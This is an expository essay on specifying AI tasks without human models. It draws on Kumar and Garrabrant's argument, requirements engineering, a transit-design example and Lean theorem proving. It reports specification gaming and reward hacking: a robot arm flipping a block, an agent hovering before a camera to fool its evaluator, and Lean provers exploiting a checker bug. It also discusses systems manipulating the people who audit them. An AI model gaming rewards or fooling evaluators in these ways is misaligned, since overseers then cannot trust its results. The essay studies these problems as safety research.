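# Specifying What an AI Should Do Without Modelling Humans

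## The specification problem and human models

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the specification problem in AI as "how to correctly specify desired (and only desired) behaviour in complex domains" in their 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*. A requirement is what people want to be true in the world. A specification is an explicit statement of what counts as success, such as a logical formula, a set of tests, or a reward function (the rule that gives a learning system points during training). Someone has to turn a requirement into a specification before a computer can use it, and the specification may omit something everybody wanted or allow something nobody wanted.

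Some tasks are easy to specify. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, mention the web test in which users pick the tiles of a picture that contain a traffic light. It is harder to specify how a robot should carry a mug across a room. The designer wants the mug moved to the right place quickly, with nothing broken, and writes a mathematical expression that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong spot. That expression is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Rudner and Toner argue that machine learning, as usually practised, forces designers to work with proxies, and that good proxies become harder to find as tasks become more complex.

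A system can satisfy the letter of a specification without achieving the intended result. This is called specification gaming, and also reward hacking when the specification is a training reward or a score. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment in which a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm collected the reward by flipping the red block upside down instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy to miss until one has seen the failure. Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward, not the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. They expect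 better algorithms to make the problem worse, because a strong optimiser can find intricate loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

Goodhart's law underlies such cases: a proxy tends to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises it hard. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a student preparing for an exam. Her score is a fair measure of what she knows if she studies the material, but if she studies past papers instead, it measures her skill at passing exams and reflects her understanding of the subject less and less as it rises.

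### Learning what people want

Most alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, addresses the specification problem by having the system learn what people want from evidence about people, rather than by writing better formulas. This is because it is often easier to judge whether an outcome is right than to define "right" in advance. A backflip, for example, is hard to define in equations. In an experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, human labellers compared pairs of videos of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of these judgements. Other systems learn from demonstrations, such as records of how people drive, but this method is limited to what people can demonstrate.

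Agents can game learned objectives too. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to learn to grasp an object while a human evaluator watched through a camera. It learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluator. The agent optimised the evaluator's impression, which was a proxy for grasping the object.

Kumar and Garrabrant use "human models" to mean the representations of people that such methods build. The term covers models of what people value, drawn from stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval. It also covers models that imitate some other part of human thinking or conduct, even if nobody set out to capture preferences. The definition is broad enough that a system trained on human writing and video very likely falls under it, whatever its makers intended.

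Kumar and Garrabrant's argument depends on a distinction between actual preferences and procedures for evaluating preferences. Actual preferences are what people want upon reflection, and people may not have full access to them. The procedures are stand-ins for these preferences, such as approval, or what looks good to someone with limited information and limited time to think. Kumar and Garrabrant count human models among the procedures. Their example is a highly accurate model of whether people would say yes or no to descriptions of outcomes. Such a model only predicts people's answers, and people sometimes approve of things they would reject on reflection. Learning from people therefore replaces a crude formula that anyone can read with a much richer proxy that is just as subject to Goodhart's law.

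Nearly all the practical safety proposals that Kumar and Garrabrant surveyed in 2019 relied on human models. These included debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers its human partner's goals from the partner's behavior. Work that did not use human models was mostly theoretical. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that some technical results might still apply if a purely algorithmic source of feedback replaced the human.

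Kumar and Garrabrant gave several reasons for wanting work on AI that does not model humans. A system that models people can produce output that looks good to them whether or not it is, so their later inspection of it is less independent. Bugs also become more dangerous. If an error makes a system pursue an objective without limit, or flips the objective's sign, an objective about abstract puzzles is safer than one close to human preferences. Knowledge of human psychology makes manipulation easier, since a system can use it to predict which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will overlook. If a system accurately encodes people's values, outsiders can influence it by threatening what those people value. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". Finally,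 a system that predicts goal-directed creatures may come to contain goal-directed parts that its designers never planned, although Kumar and Garrabrant thought this added only a small amount of risk. They did not present these reasons as decisive. They advised designers to model humans very well or not at all, and to decide early which to attempt.

### The demand and its four difficulties

A designer who gives up human models also gives up the indirect answer to the specification problem, and needs another. Kumar and Garrabrant write that either humans alone or systems that do not model humans would have to turn useful tasks into "well-specified, human-independent tasks".

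A human-independent task is one whose success people can state and check without reference to human preferences, judgement or behaviour. Being well-specified is a separate condition. "Get 90% of passengers to report that they are satisfied" is a precise target, but it depends on people. "Build a bridge that will not collapse" doesn't refer to anyone's preferences, but it leaves the load, wind and lifetime of the bridge unspecified. An AI system that understands people also may not write the specification for another that does not, because the first system would then contain the human model and raise the same worries.

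Kumar and Garrabrant admit four difficulties with avoiding human models, the first of which is usefulness. Systems that model people have a direct source of information about what is worth doing, and it is much less obvious how to put a system without that source to good use. Even if researchers had completely solved some hard human-independent task, such as proving theorems or manufacturing objects with atomic precision, it is unclear how anyone would use the solution to bring about a better future. Giving everyone, or a few people, access to a superintelligent system with none of their values in it does not obviously lead to a world in which those values prevail.

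Human models can also be implicit, when information about humans enters unintentionally through the choice of task, concepts or data. For example, a transit network exists for human riders, so it is hard to describe the task of designing one without describing them. Abstract puzzles contain less information about humans, but they still carry traces of whoever composed them, especially if the composer designed the puzzle to encode a more human problem. Human-independence therefore seems to be a matter of degree, which the definition above does not capture.

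Explicit specifications are also fragile because the people who write them usually leave out something they care about, as the Lego reward shows on a small scale. The common response is to make specifications more high-level and indirect and let the machine work out exactly what it should do, which the post calls "do what I mean". But Kumar and Garrabrant could not see how to automate the step from a vaguely defined task to a correct specification without modelling humans. Of the difficulties they list, this one most weakens their own demand. If they are right, systems that do not model humans cannot yet do this conversion, so people must do all of it.

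Even with perfect specifications, performance would remain a difficulty, because modelling humans may be the best way to do certain tasks. A system that takes over some piece of human thinking may have to reproduce that thinking, and in doing so it may pick up a lot of information about human preferences that is hard to separate out. Developers who avoid human models could then end up with a weaker product.

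### Domain assumptions, specification and requirement

The 2019 post describes the conversion it calls for but gives no method. Software engineers have long had a similar job, turning what a customer wants into something a machine can execute. Requirements engineering is the branch of their field that deals with this step. In "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (January 1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out a framework that, Zave writes, makes it possible to determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully. Kaindl and Ferdigg have already linked the field to AI safety. *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety* starts from their worry that people may be unable to specify a superintelligence's objective precisely.

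The scheme sorts statements by grammatical mood. A domain assumption is in the indicative: it describes the world as it is, with or without the machine. A requirement is in the optative, the mood of wishes, and describes the world as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. A specification is optative too, but according to the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary that draws on the 1997 paper, it must also be directly implementable. In practice this restricts it to things that the machine can sense or control. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, points out that a machine usually has no access to the phenomena that define its purpose, and so the domain assumptions have to bridge the gap. In symbols, with W for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement:

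W, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that the statements on its left together imply the one on its right. If the world is as W describes and the machine behaves as S prescribes, then R must hold. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde adds that the statements must be consistent with one another, because anything follows from a contradiction.

A railway level crossing illustrates the scheme. In the version Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) give their students in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, R is that the gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing. S is a rule for the gate's controller to lower the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. S does not imply R by itself. It also needs W, which is that the gate takes ten seconds to come down and trains travel at less than 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). A train then needs more than ten seconds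 to cover the 200 metres, so the gate is down before it arrives.

Now suppose W is false because the railway has introduced a service that runs at 30 metres per second. The train covers the distance in under seven seconds and enters the crossing while the gate is still moving, even though the controller has met its specification.

It is also possible that W is true and S is too weak. With a trigger at 100 metres, a train travelling at 18 metres per second would reach the crossing in less than six seconds, well before the gate was down. The original rule has a subtler gap, because it tells the controller to lower the gate but not how long to keep it down. A controller that raised the gate two seconds after lowering it would comply, and a slow train would meet an open crossing. Godfrey and colleagues count the argument as sufficient once both assumptions are in place, presumably because any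 human reader fills this gap from common sense, but an automated search for the cheapest compliant controller might well fail to do so.

The requirement R can be wrong even when the implication holds. For example, the gate may be down while the train is in the crossing, but with a car trapped between the barriers. This satisfies the requirement as written, but people wanted nobody to be on the rails. Godfrey and colleagues raise this doubt when they ask whether cars and pedestrians have time to clear the tracks, and whether the falling gate would get in their way.

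If R is repaired to require that nobody is on the track, W has to cover how fast pedestrians walk and whether drivers stop for a falling gate or try to beat it. The engineers now have a small model of human behaviour, even though the controller contains none. This is consistent with Kumar and Garrabrant's demand, since humans do the converting, but the safety of the crossing depends on that model being right. Van Lamsweerde calls such assumptions expectations, because they prescribe conduct that the machine cannot enforce. Engineers can sometimes remove them by changing the physical environment. A traffic light prevents collisions only if drivers obey it, and Godfrey and colleagues imagine replacing that assumption with steel walls that pop up on red, though the walls would still depend on working hardware and a power supply.

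Errors in W are probably the hardest to notice, because so much of W goes unwritten. Van Lamsweerde cites an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. Its braking logic relied on the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway, which is false when the tyres aquaplane. He thinks this assumption might have caused the serious incident that followed. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar error in a simulator, where a robot meant to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designers had made incorrect assumptions about the simulated physics. Krakovna and colleagues write that such assumptions are more likely to be details the designer never thought of than explicit ones, and that more of them slip in as tasks grow.

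The scheme also separates work that a computer could take over from work that it could not. Whether a program satisfies S is objective once S is precise enough, and Easterbrook thinks a computer could conceivably check it. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) call this kind of check verification in *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety. They distinguish it from validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society. Validation includes finding out whether W fits the actual world and whether R captures what people need, and no proof from W and S can settle either. Godfrey and colleagues treat the formula as a guideline because W and R both describe a world that is not formal, and they add that S also becomes informal when the machine is a learned one. This tempers Zave's claim somewhat, because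 the scheme fixes what a complete argument would consist of, but engineers can still be wrong about whether they have one.

Any attempt to make a task well-specified and human-independent raises three questions: what the designers specified, what the specification left out, and where knowledge of humans came back in, whether through the assumptions, the data or the choice of requirement.

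## Designing a city's transit system

*Thoughts on Human Models* uses the running example of a new city that needs a mass transit system. Its planners have an AI system that could design one. They think they have probably solved the safety problems but are not sure, so they first run the system in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on data for an imaginary city. Then they try more outlandish data to see how the system copes with unfamiliar conditions. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other evidence in their favour. The planners now have to decide whether to run the system on the real city's data and build what it proposes.

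### What the planners' approval is worth

Kumar and Garrabrant think an important factor in that decision is whether the system models humans. The planners rely on human judgement to evaluate the sandbox designs, because they have no other way to measure whether a design satisfies people's actual preferences. A system that models humans can search for designs that people will approve of. Much of what makes people approve of a transit design also makes it good, but where approval and quality differ, the search will favour approval. If a system knows only about tracks, trains and timetables, people's approval of its design is better evidence that the design is good.

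Kumar and Garrabrant describe what the planners want as an independent audit, which is a check on the output by a judgement that nobody optimised the system to satisfy. They give no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the system could produce 1,000 candidate designs, of which 100 are good, and the planners approve 90 of the good ones. If 5% of the 900 bad designs also look good, the planners approve those 45 too, and an approved design is good with probability 90/135, or 0.67. Now suppose the system has learned what pleases its judges, and 60% of the bad designs look good. The planners approve 540 bad designs along with the same 90 good ones, and the probability falls to 90/630, or 0.14. The pass rate also rises from 13.5% to 63%, which the planners might well mistake for progress.

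How much the planners learn when a design passes depends on the ratio between the two approval rates. In the first case a good design is 18 times as likely to pass as a bad one, and in the second only 1.5 times as likely. If the ratio fell to 1, the planners would learn nothing from a pass, and their estimate would stay at the 10% they started from.

The comparison somewhat favours Kumar and Garrabrant's argument because it assumes that 10% of candidates are good in both cases. A system that understands riders might produce better designs. If 57% of its candidates were good, a design that passed even the weakened audit would again be good with probability 0.67. So the argument shows that human models make approval weaker evidence, but not that they make the final design worse. In a later discussion of the post, one critic granted that fewer independent audits raise the risk but thought this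 mattered far less than getting the system right in the first place. Relying on this is difficult because the planners can observe only the share of candidates that look good, and may not learn how many are good until the trains are running.

People also prefer not to be fooled, and a system that had learned this preference correctly would not fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant reply that the planners would then be relying heavily on the system to have learned that preference and to act on it. If it does not do both, they should expect to be fooled to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one, as it often would be in transit. The system could make a timetable look excellent by assuming that every train can turn round in forty seconds, which is easier than finding a layout in which trains can do so.

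A commenter on the post used a toy calculation to show the value of independence. Suppose there are three safety measures, each with a 60% chance of working in an accident, and any one of them is enough. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If they always fail together, it is 60%, no better than having one. When people audit a system that has modelled them, the situation is closer to the second case.

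### Debugging against the audit

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. If the planners find a flaw in the sandbox, they will probably reject the design, debug the system and try again. Over many rounds this selects for versions of the system whose output gets past the planners, even though no version contains a model of them. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation.

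In the illustrative figures, if the planners drew fresh designs until one passed, that design would still be good with probability 0.67. Repairing rejected designs can lower this probability, because some repairs fix the fault the planners noticed and others only hide it. Suppose that engineers take the rejected bad designs of the first case and turn 200 of them into good designs that pass, while another 200 stay bad but now look good. The planners have then approved 535 designs, of which 290 are good, so the probability drops to 0.54. If the engineers had fixed 200 designs but hidden the faults in only 100, it would have stayed at 0.67.

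Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker and less worrying than optimisation inside the system, which operates more often. That seems right as long as people do the debugging. A team may repeat the loop a few dozen times, while a system can check every candidate against an internal model of its judges. The gap would narrow if the team automated its debugging and ran thousands of rounds.

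Other commenters looked for ways to keep the human model and recover some of the independence. One proposed training the system on transit designs that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and having it find many different models that fit the labels. The system would then choose a design that all the models accept, or choose one that half of them accept and test it on the other half. The commenter argued that a city needs an acceptable transit system more than an optimal one, and that the models need not include people's actual preferences, as long as some model vetoes a design whenever those preferences would. This would probably catch errors specific to one model. It would do less about errors in the labels, since every model has to fit the same ones. If all the labellers overlook the same danger, the held-back models may also fail to detect it.

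Another suggestion was for the designers to deliberately distort the approval signal they give the system, then check whether it still avoids outcomes that are very bad by the undistorted signal. For transit, they might train it on the verdicts of people who saw the timetable but not the accident forecasts, then have people who saw both assess the result. If those people found nothing very bad, that would show that the system withstands that distortion. It would be weaker evidence that the system can handle the gap between what informed people approve of and what they want on reflection, because nobody has a measure of what people want on reflection to check the result against.

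### Writing the task without the riders

The alternative is to give the system a task that does not mention people's approval. Transit looks like a favourable case for this. One commenter called the division unusually straightforward because concise metrics such as reliability and travel time don't involve humans, whereas nobody can write down human values in general so briefly.

A first specification might be the lowest average travel time between stops, with 95% of trains running within two minutes of the timetable and a total cost below a fixed sum. A program could check all of this from a map, a timetable and a price list.

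An optimiser could satisfy the travel-time clause with a stop at each end of one street. The planners might then require a stop in every square kilometre, but a reservoir would get the same service as a housing estate. They care about the journeys people make, so they weight each pair of places by the number of people who travel between them. That table of trips is a record of human behaviour. A new city has no such record, so somebody must use data from other cities to forecast where its residents will live and work and how many of them will drive. The forecast also depends on the design, because people move closer to fast lines and drive less when the trains are good. A fixed table would go out of date as the optimiser changed the network, so the planners need a table that responds to the network, which is a model of human behaviour.

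Even with a correct table, an average doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose nine-tenths of journeys take 30 minutes and the remaining tenth, from the outskirts, take 60, so the average is 33. A new design cuts the short journeys to 28 minutes and lengthens the long ones to 75. The average falls to 32.7, so the new design counts as an improvement under the specification. To rule it out, the planners could cap the longest journey or give more weight to slow ones. Either way, they have to decide how many minutes saved for other people would justify adding 15 minutes to one person's journey, which they can't work out from the map.

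Reliability measures also have loopholes. An operator can pad the timetable until nothing is ever late, or cancel a delayed train so that it isn't counted. A late train at three in the morning counts the same as one at eight, when far more people are waiting. Measuring delay per passenger fixes these problems reasonably well, but it again requires the table of trips, along with some account of what passengers do when their train doesn't come.

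The cost clause favours routes through cheap land. Even a new city is built on somebody's land, and where land is cheap, the people who lose their homes are often poor. The budget includes the price of a house but not how much leaving it matters to the family. The planners could limit the number of households that have to move, or add a charge for each one, but choosing the figure requires a judgement about people's interests.

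None of the three metrics measures safety or comfort. A design can improve travel time and cost by running trains faster, thinning the barriers, and packing the carriages so that fewer trains carry the same number of riders. A limit on expected deaths requires assumptions about how people behave at platform edges and whether they cross the tracks, like those about pedestrians at the level crossing. Limits on crowding and acceleration can be stated in purely physical terms, but their values depend on how close together people will tolerate standing and how hard a jolt makes them fall.

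These repairs make the specification a much longer list of numbers, but a program can still check most of it. The program can treat riders as units of flow through a network, with no model of what a rider is, except where the forecast has to respond to the design. Although humans did the conversion to numbers, the system still receives a lot of information about humans, as *Thoughts on Human Models* predicts for this example.

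How much this matters depends on what the information is about. A table of trips shows where people go at eight in the morning, but very little about which arguments would persuade a planning committee. One commenter made a similar point against the claim that a system that models humans is close to one that manipulates them. In the commenter's example, a data scientist at a police department trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. Few people would say that this model is close to one that commits the perfect crime. The audit argument is about knowledge of the judges, and a specification can contain many facts about riders without including most of that knowledge. But the judges are people too, so information about what makes a carriage feel safe is also some evidence of what will look safe to the planners.

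The repairs weaken the audit in another way. Suppose the planners reject a design because the trains are too crowded, and add a cap on passengers per square metre. The system now optimises its designs to meet the cap, so the crowding figure is no longer an independent check. This is the debugging loop again, applied to the specification. The planners could hold some criteria back from the objective, such as evacuation times, and test them only afterwards, but then the search would not select for designs that do well on them.

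### Shah's argument from information

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in a comment on the post that this trade-off is unavoidable. He did not dispute the reasoning about the dangers, but he disagreed with the post's main argument because he thought AI systems will contain human models and researchers should work out how to deal with them.

Shah starts from the very large space of behaviours, or goals, that an AI system could have. Picking out what people want takes information, which he measures in bits, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. He argues that the most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits about what humans want and interpret them correctly. In his view, a system with a good idea of what people want understands people very well, and so can model them, perhaps implicitly. Depriving it of those bits avoids the dangers but artificially limits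 its usefulness. He compares Siri, which he takes to be mostly rule-based, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

Suppose a city has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible transit designs, and each metric rules out exactly half of those that remain. Travel time, reliability and cost together supply three bits and leave 131,072 designs. Four more metrics, for who travels, safety, displacement and comfort, reduce the number to 8,192. Choosing a single design would take another thirteen bits, but the planners have already used the criteria that are easy to name. The remaining criteria are things people recognise when they see them, such as whether a station is pleasant to wait in. The natural way to get the last bits would be to ask people or predict their answers, which requires a human model.

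A rule can halve the set of designs without supplying any information about what people want, for example by discarding every design with an odd serial number. Metrics also overlap, so a second one that mostly repeats the first removes fewer than half of the remaining designs. Shah's condition that the system must interpret the bits correctly addresses part of this problem. He worried, for instance, that a penalty on side effects strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would lead to a system that never does anything, because it would treat a small amount of information as if it settled the whole question.

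The argument is strongest when only one or very few designs are acceptable. If 10% of the designs are good, as in the audit example, picking out those roughly 105,000 designs takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Three metrics that never discarded a good design would leave a set in which 80% were good. A city that will settle for an acceptable system therefore needs far less information than one that insists on the best, although real metrics are not that well chosen.

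The bits that select a design also need not contain knowledge of humans. A person could supply all twenty bits by reading out a design's serial number, and the system would be no better at predicting people. Some short requirements rule out a great many designs. With a hundred possible station sites, each either used or not, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Requiring that the tunnels stand up and the lines connect may eliminate nearly all of them, but working out which ones takes physics and geometry. The only fact about people involved is that they don't want the tunnels to collapse on them. For a single, narrow task, Shah therefore infers too quickly that a system with many bits about what people want can model people.

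The argument that an AI needs human models is more convincing for a general assistant. Planners can't write each list of numbers in advance for a system that must do the right thing in every new city, and then in hospitals and schools. Some general understanding of people is probably the most compact way to store that much information about what they want. Shah made the same point about the approaches that Kumar and Garrabrant list as free of human models, such as containment and penalties on side effects. He thought these approaches seemed to avoid human models because their proponents argue only that they are safe, and that they would need human models to be useful. He thought tools with formal specifications might be an exception, although he expected their usefulness to have an upper limit too.

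Shah also doubted that developers would accept the loss. He thought that avoiding human models was probably technically feasible, but that it would only help if nobody built the most useful systems before someone had solved the problems with human models. That would take very strong global coordination, or a single developer so far ahead that it could hold back. A city council can choose a plainer transit design fairly easily, but a company whose competitors sell a more helpful assistant is under more pressure.

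### Whether ordinary concepts are already human

Shah's argument concerns how much a system must know about what people want. Another commenter thought human models would enter even earlier, through the concepts used to state a task. In this commenter's view, practically any useful ontology (the set of categories used to describe the world) is implicitly human. The only possible exception was quantum field theory, the physics of fundamental particles and forces, and the commenter was not certain even of that.

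The commenter gave the example of measuring side effects. Proposed methods usually treat many slightly different states of the world as the same, which physicists call coarse-graining. Somebody has to decide which differences to ignore, and people tend to ignore the ones they do not care about. The transit specification also relies on coarse-graining. "A completed journey" covers countless arrangements of atoms in which a passenger is at the right station, whether she is rested or exhausted, with or without her suitcase. The planners group these together because they care about arrival. Unless someone thought to exclude injuries, a passenger who arrived with a broken arm would also count as having completed her journey.

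A reply in the same thread was that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, not to be human-independent for its own sake. If a definition of "human-independent" implies that only fundamental physics is safe, the definition is wrong, and researchers should go back to their concrete reasons for avoiding human models. For the transit system, those reasons include keeping the planners' judgement independent and denying the AI the knowledge of psychology it would need to manipulate them. The concept of a station doesn't obviously undermine either aim, even though only creatures that travel would have come up with it.

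The first commenter conceded some ground but still thought quantum field theory could serve as a benchmark, since comparing a specification with it would help show where human modelling enters and where Goodhart's law may therefore apply. The commenter also distinguished the total amount of human modelling from how explicit it is. Developers who push hard to reduce the total may end up with systems that model humans less, but mostly in implicit ways that are hard to understand. The person replying agreed that the trade-offs were the central difficulty. Another commenter feared that people would fail to notice their own presence in the hardware, data and design, and thought this more likely than a system truly free of humans.

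The reply seems right about the standard. An audit can stay honest without describing a railway in terms of particles, and information about door widths is harmless, unlike information about the planners' blind spots. But the standard only helps if the designers can tell which information a system has, and the objection about implicit models concerns whether they can. Planners can read a table of trips and see roughly what it reveals about people. If the system has instead learned its categories from the archives of other cities' transit authorities, it has also taken in the arguments that persuaded past planning committees, and the planners would have no similar table to inspect.

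## Proving theorems in a formal language

*Thoughts on Human Models* gives theorem proving as an example of a complex task that is well-specified and human-independent. A proof is valid or invalid whatever anyone thinks of it, whereas a transit design is good only if it serves its riders. A computer can check the proof, so a system gains nothing by making an invalid proof look good to people.

### Statement, proof and kernel

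A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematics in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. Much recent AI work uses one called Lean, together with Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. A Lean theorem consists of a statement, such as "a + b = b + a for all natural numbers a and b", and a proof, which is a formal object that must establish exactly that statement. Users rarely write this object out in full. They (or an AI system) give commands such as "use induction" or "simplify this equation", and Lean builds the object from them. A small program called the kernel then checks it against fixed logical rules and accepts or rejects it.

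The kernel checks only the finished proof, so the proof can come from a professor, a language model or a random search. The placeholder "sorry" marks a missing proof in the file, and the AI system's job is to replace it with a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and several universities, describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements drawn largely from research mathematics. Under its rules, a solution is correct only if the kernel accepts it and it uses no axioms (statements assumed without proof) beyond Lean's three standard ones. Otherwise, a prover could add the theorem itself as an axiom.

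In requirements engineering terms, the formal statement is the specification S, and the requirement R is a proof of what the mathematician had in mind. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses that the kernel guarantees only that a proof proves the formal statement. It can't establish that this statement matches the informal problem, or that the informal problem was correct.

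The software around the kernel can also have loopholes. Before Lean version 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without producing a theorem that had passed the ordinary kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. They expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that increases their reward. This is ordinary reward hacking. The remedies are a patched version of Lean, a list of the axioms each proof used, and a second, stricter checker, none of which requires any knowledge of people.

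### A statement with a missing condition

An old problem asks whether a box can have edges, face diagonals and a long diagonal through the middle that are all whole numbers. By Pythagoras' theorem, this means finding positive whole numbers a, b and c for which each of these sums is a perfect square:

a² + b², a² + c², b² + c², a² + b² + c²

Suppose someone writes in Lean that there are natural numbers a, b and c for which all four sums are squares, but forgets to require that the numbers be positive. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so a prover can set a, b and c to 0, which makes every sum 0, the square of 0. The kernel accepts the proof, so a hard problem appears to be solved.

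The formaliser might then add that the edges cannot all be zero. But a = 0, b = 3 and c = 4, which describes a flat rectangle, still works because the sums are 9, 16, 25 and 25, all perfect squares. The statement needs three conditions, 0 < a, 0 < b and 0 < c, which a mathematician would hardly think to state because everyone knows that a box has a height.

Other errors come from Lean's conventions. Division has to return something for every input, so 2/0 is 0, and subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is also 0. A formula that looks right may therefore mean something else in Lean. A formaliser can also write conditions that contradict each other, which makes the theorem trivially true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this in an early statement from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. Other mistakes make a statement false, so no prover can prove it.

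It can be hard to tell whether an omitted hypothesis matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example is a textbook exercise about a linear map T on a vector space V. The exercise asks for a subspace U of V on which T sends only the zero vector to zero but still takes every value it takes on V. The textbook assumes that V is finite-dimensional, and the Lean version doesn't. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this assumption essential, but that appears to be a mistake. The axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, implies that every subspace of any vector space has a complement, and a complement of the subspace that T sends to zero is a suitable U. The Lean statement is more general than the exercise but still true.

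### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave the company's AI system Aristotle a Lean statement of Erdős problem 124 from the Formal Conjectures collection. Aristotle produced a complete Lean proof by itself.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the documentation page for the Lean statement, gives the problem as follows. Take several different whole numbers d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, as number bases, and suppose that

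1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

If the values of 1/(d − 1) for a set of bases d add up to at least 1, can every sufficiently large integer be written as a sum of numbers, at most one for each base, that use only the digits 0 and 1 in their own base? The bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. With these bases, 20 can be written as 13 + 7, because 13 is 111 in base 3 and 7 is 10 in base 7.

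A number with only the digits 0 and 1 is a sum of distinct powers of its base. So the question is whether every large integer is a sum of terms from the lists 1, 3, 9, …; 1, 4, 16, …; and so on, with each term used at most once. Brown's criterion, a known result, settles this. When all the powers are put in one ascending list, every positive integer is such a sum if the list starts with 1 and each later term is at most one more than the sum of the terms before it.

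To check the condition, let x be the next term in the list. For each base d, the powers already used are 1, d, …, dⁿ⁻¹, where dⁿ is at least x. Their sum is (dⁿ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Summing over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) sum to at least 1. So x is at most one more than the running total, as the criterion requires.

The harder version of the problem excludes the smallest powers, starting with 1. Each base's running total then falls short by a fixed amount, so the argument no longer works. The bases must also have no common factor, since sums of multiples of 3, for example, are always multiples of 3. Aristotle proved only the version that includes the 1s.

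Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, and that nobody noticed the problem followed from Brown's criterion until Alexeev ran Aristotle on it. In the Lean Zulip thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom wrote that Erdős posed the hard version in a 1996 paper with three co-authors and the easy version in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. Bloom thought it possible that Erdős meant the hard version in 1997 and miswrote it, though he called this pure speculation.

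Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as a misformalisation that nobody detected until an AI found a trivial proof. Bloom's account seems fairer. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement did at first contain an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Aristotle settled a question that Erdős had asked in print. It is unclear whether he meant to ask it, and resolving that would take knowledge of Erdős and his papers. Kevin Buzzard, another mathematician in the thread, said that before anyone got excited, someone who cared about Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was correct. Bloom does similar work for the whole list. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that when Erdős had stated a problem ambiguously, Bloom worked out the most sensible version.

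### How many statements are faulty

Audits of the collections that researchers use to test provers give some idea of how common faults like the one in Problem 124 are. The best-known collection is miniF2F, which pairs 488 school and competition problems with formal statements. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all of it by hand and found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half the problems. They list 88 formal statements as simplified, 81 as excessively simplified and 16 as unprovable. If these groups don't overlap, that is 185 statements, or 38%.

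The simplified statements had inflated the provers' scores. On the 45 excessively simplified problems in the test half, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 37 of the original statements but only 27 of the corrected ones. Unprovable statements lower scores instead. Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 such statements from several collections. Two provers that had solved none of the originals then solved three and two of the repaired versions, respectively. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out within a collection, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the collection's statements are sound.

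Ammanamanchi and colleagues also ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five collections, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, and a machine could prove that something was wrong in 398 of these cases. Neither number gives an error rate, because many of the versions are copies of one another and most warnings concern patterns that may be harmless, such as a division whose denominator might be zero.

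Faults survive in more carefully reviewed collections too. Reviewers with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics check each contribution to Formal Conjectures, but the maintainers have still had to fix 291 misformalisations. An audit of 100 of its statements found 14 that were unfaithful, which the paper treats as a lower bound. Seven of the 14 differed slightly in meaning from the intended problem but were still valid and at least as hard, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. A prover could get credit for a result it hadn't achieved only on the three weaker statements.

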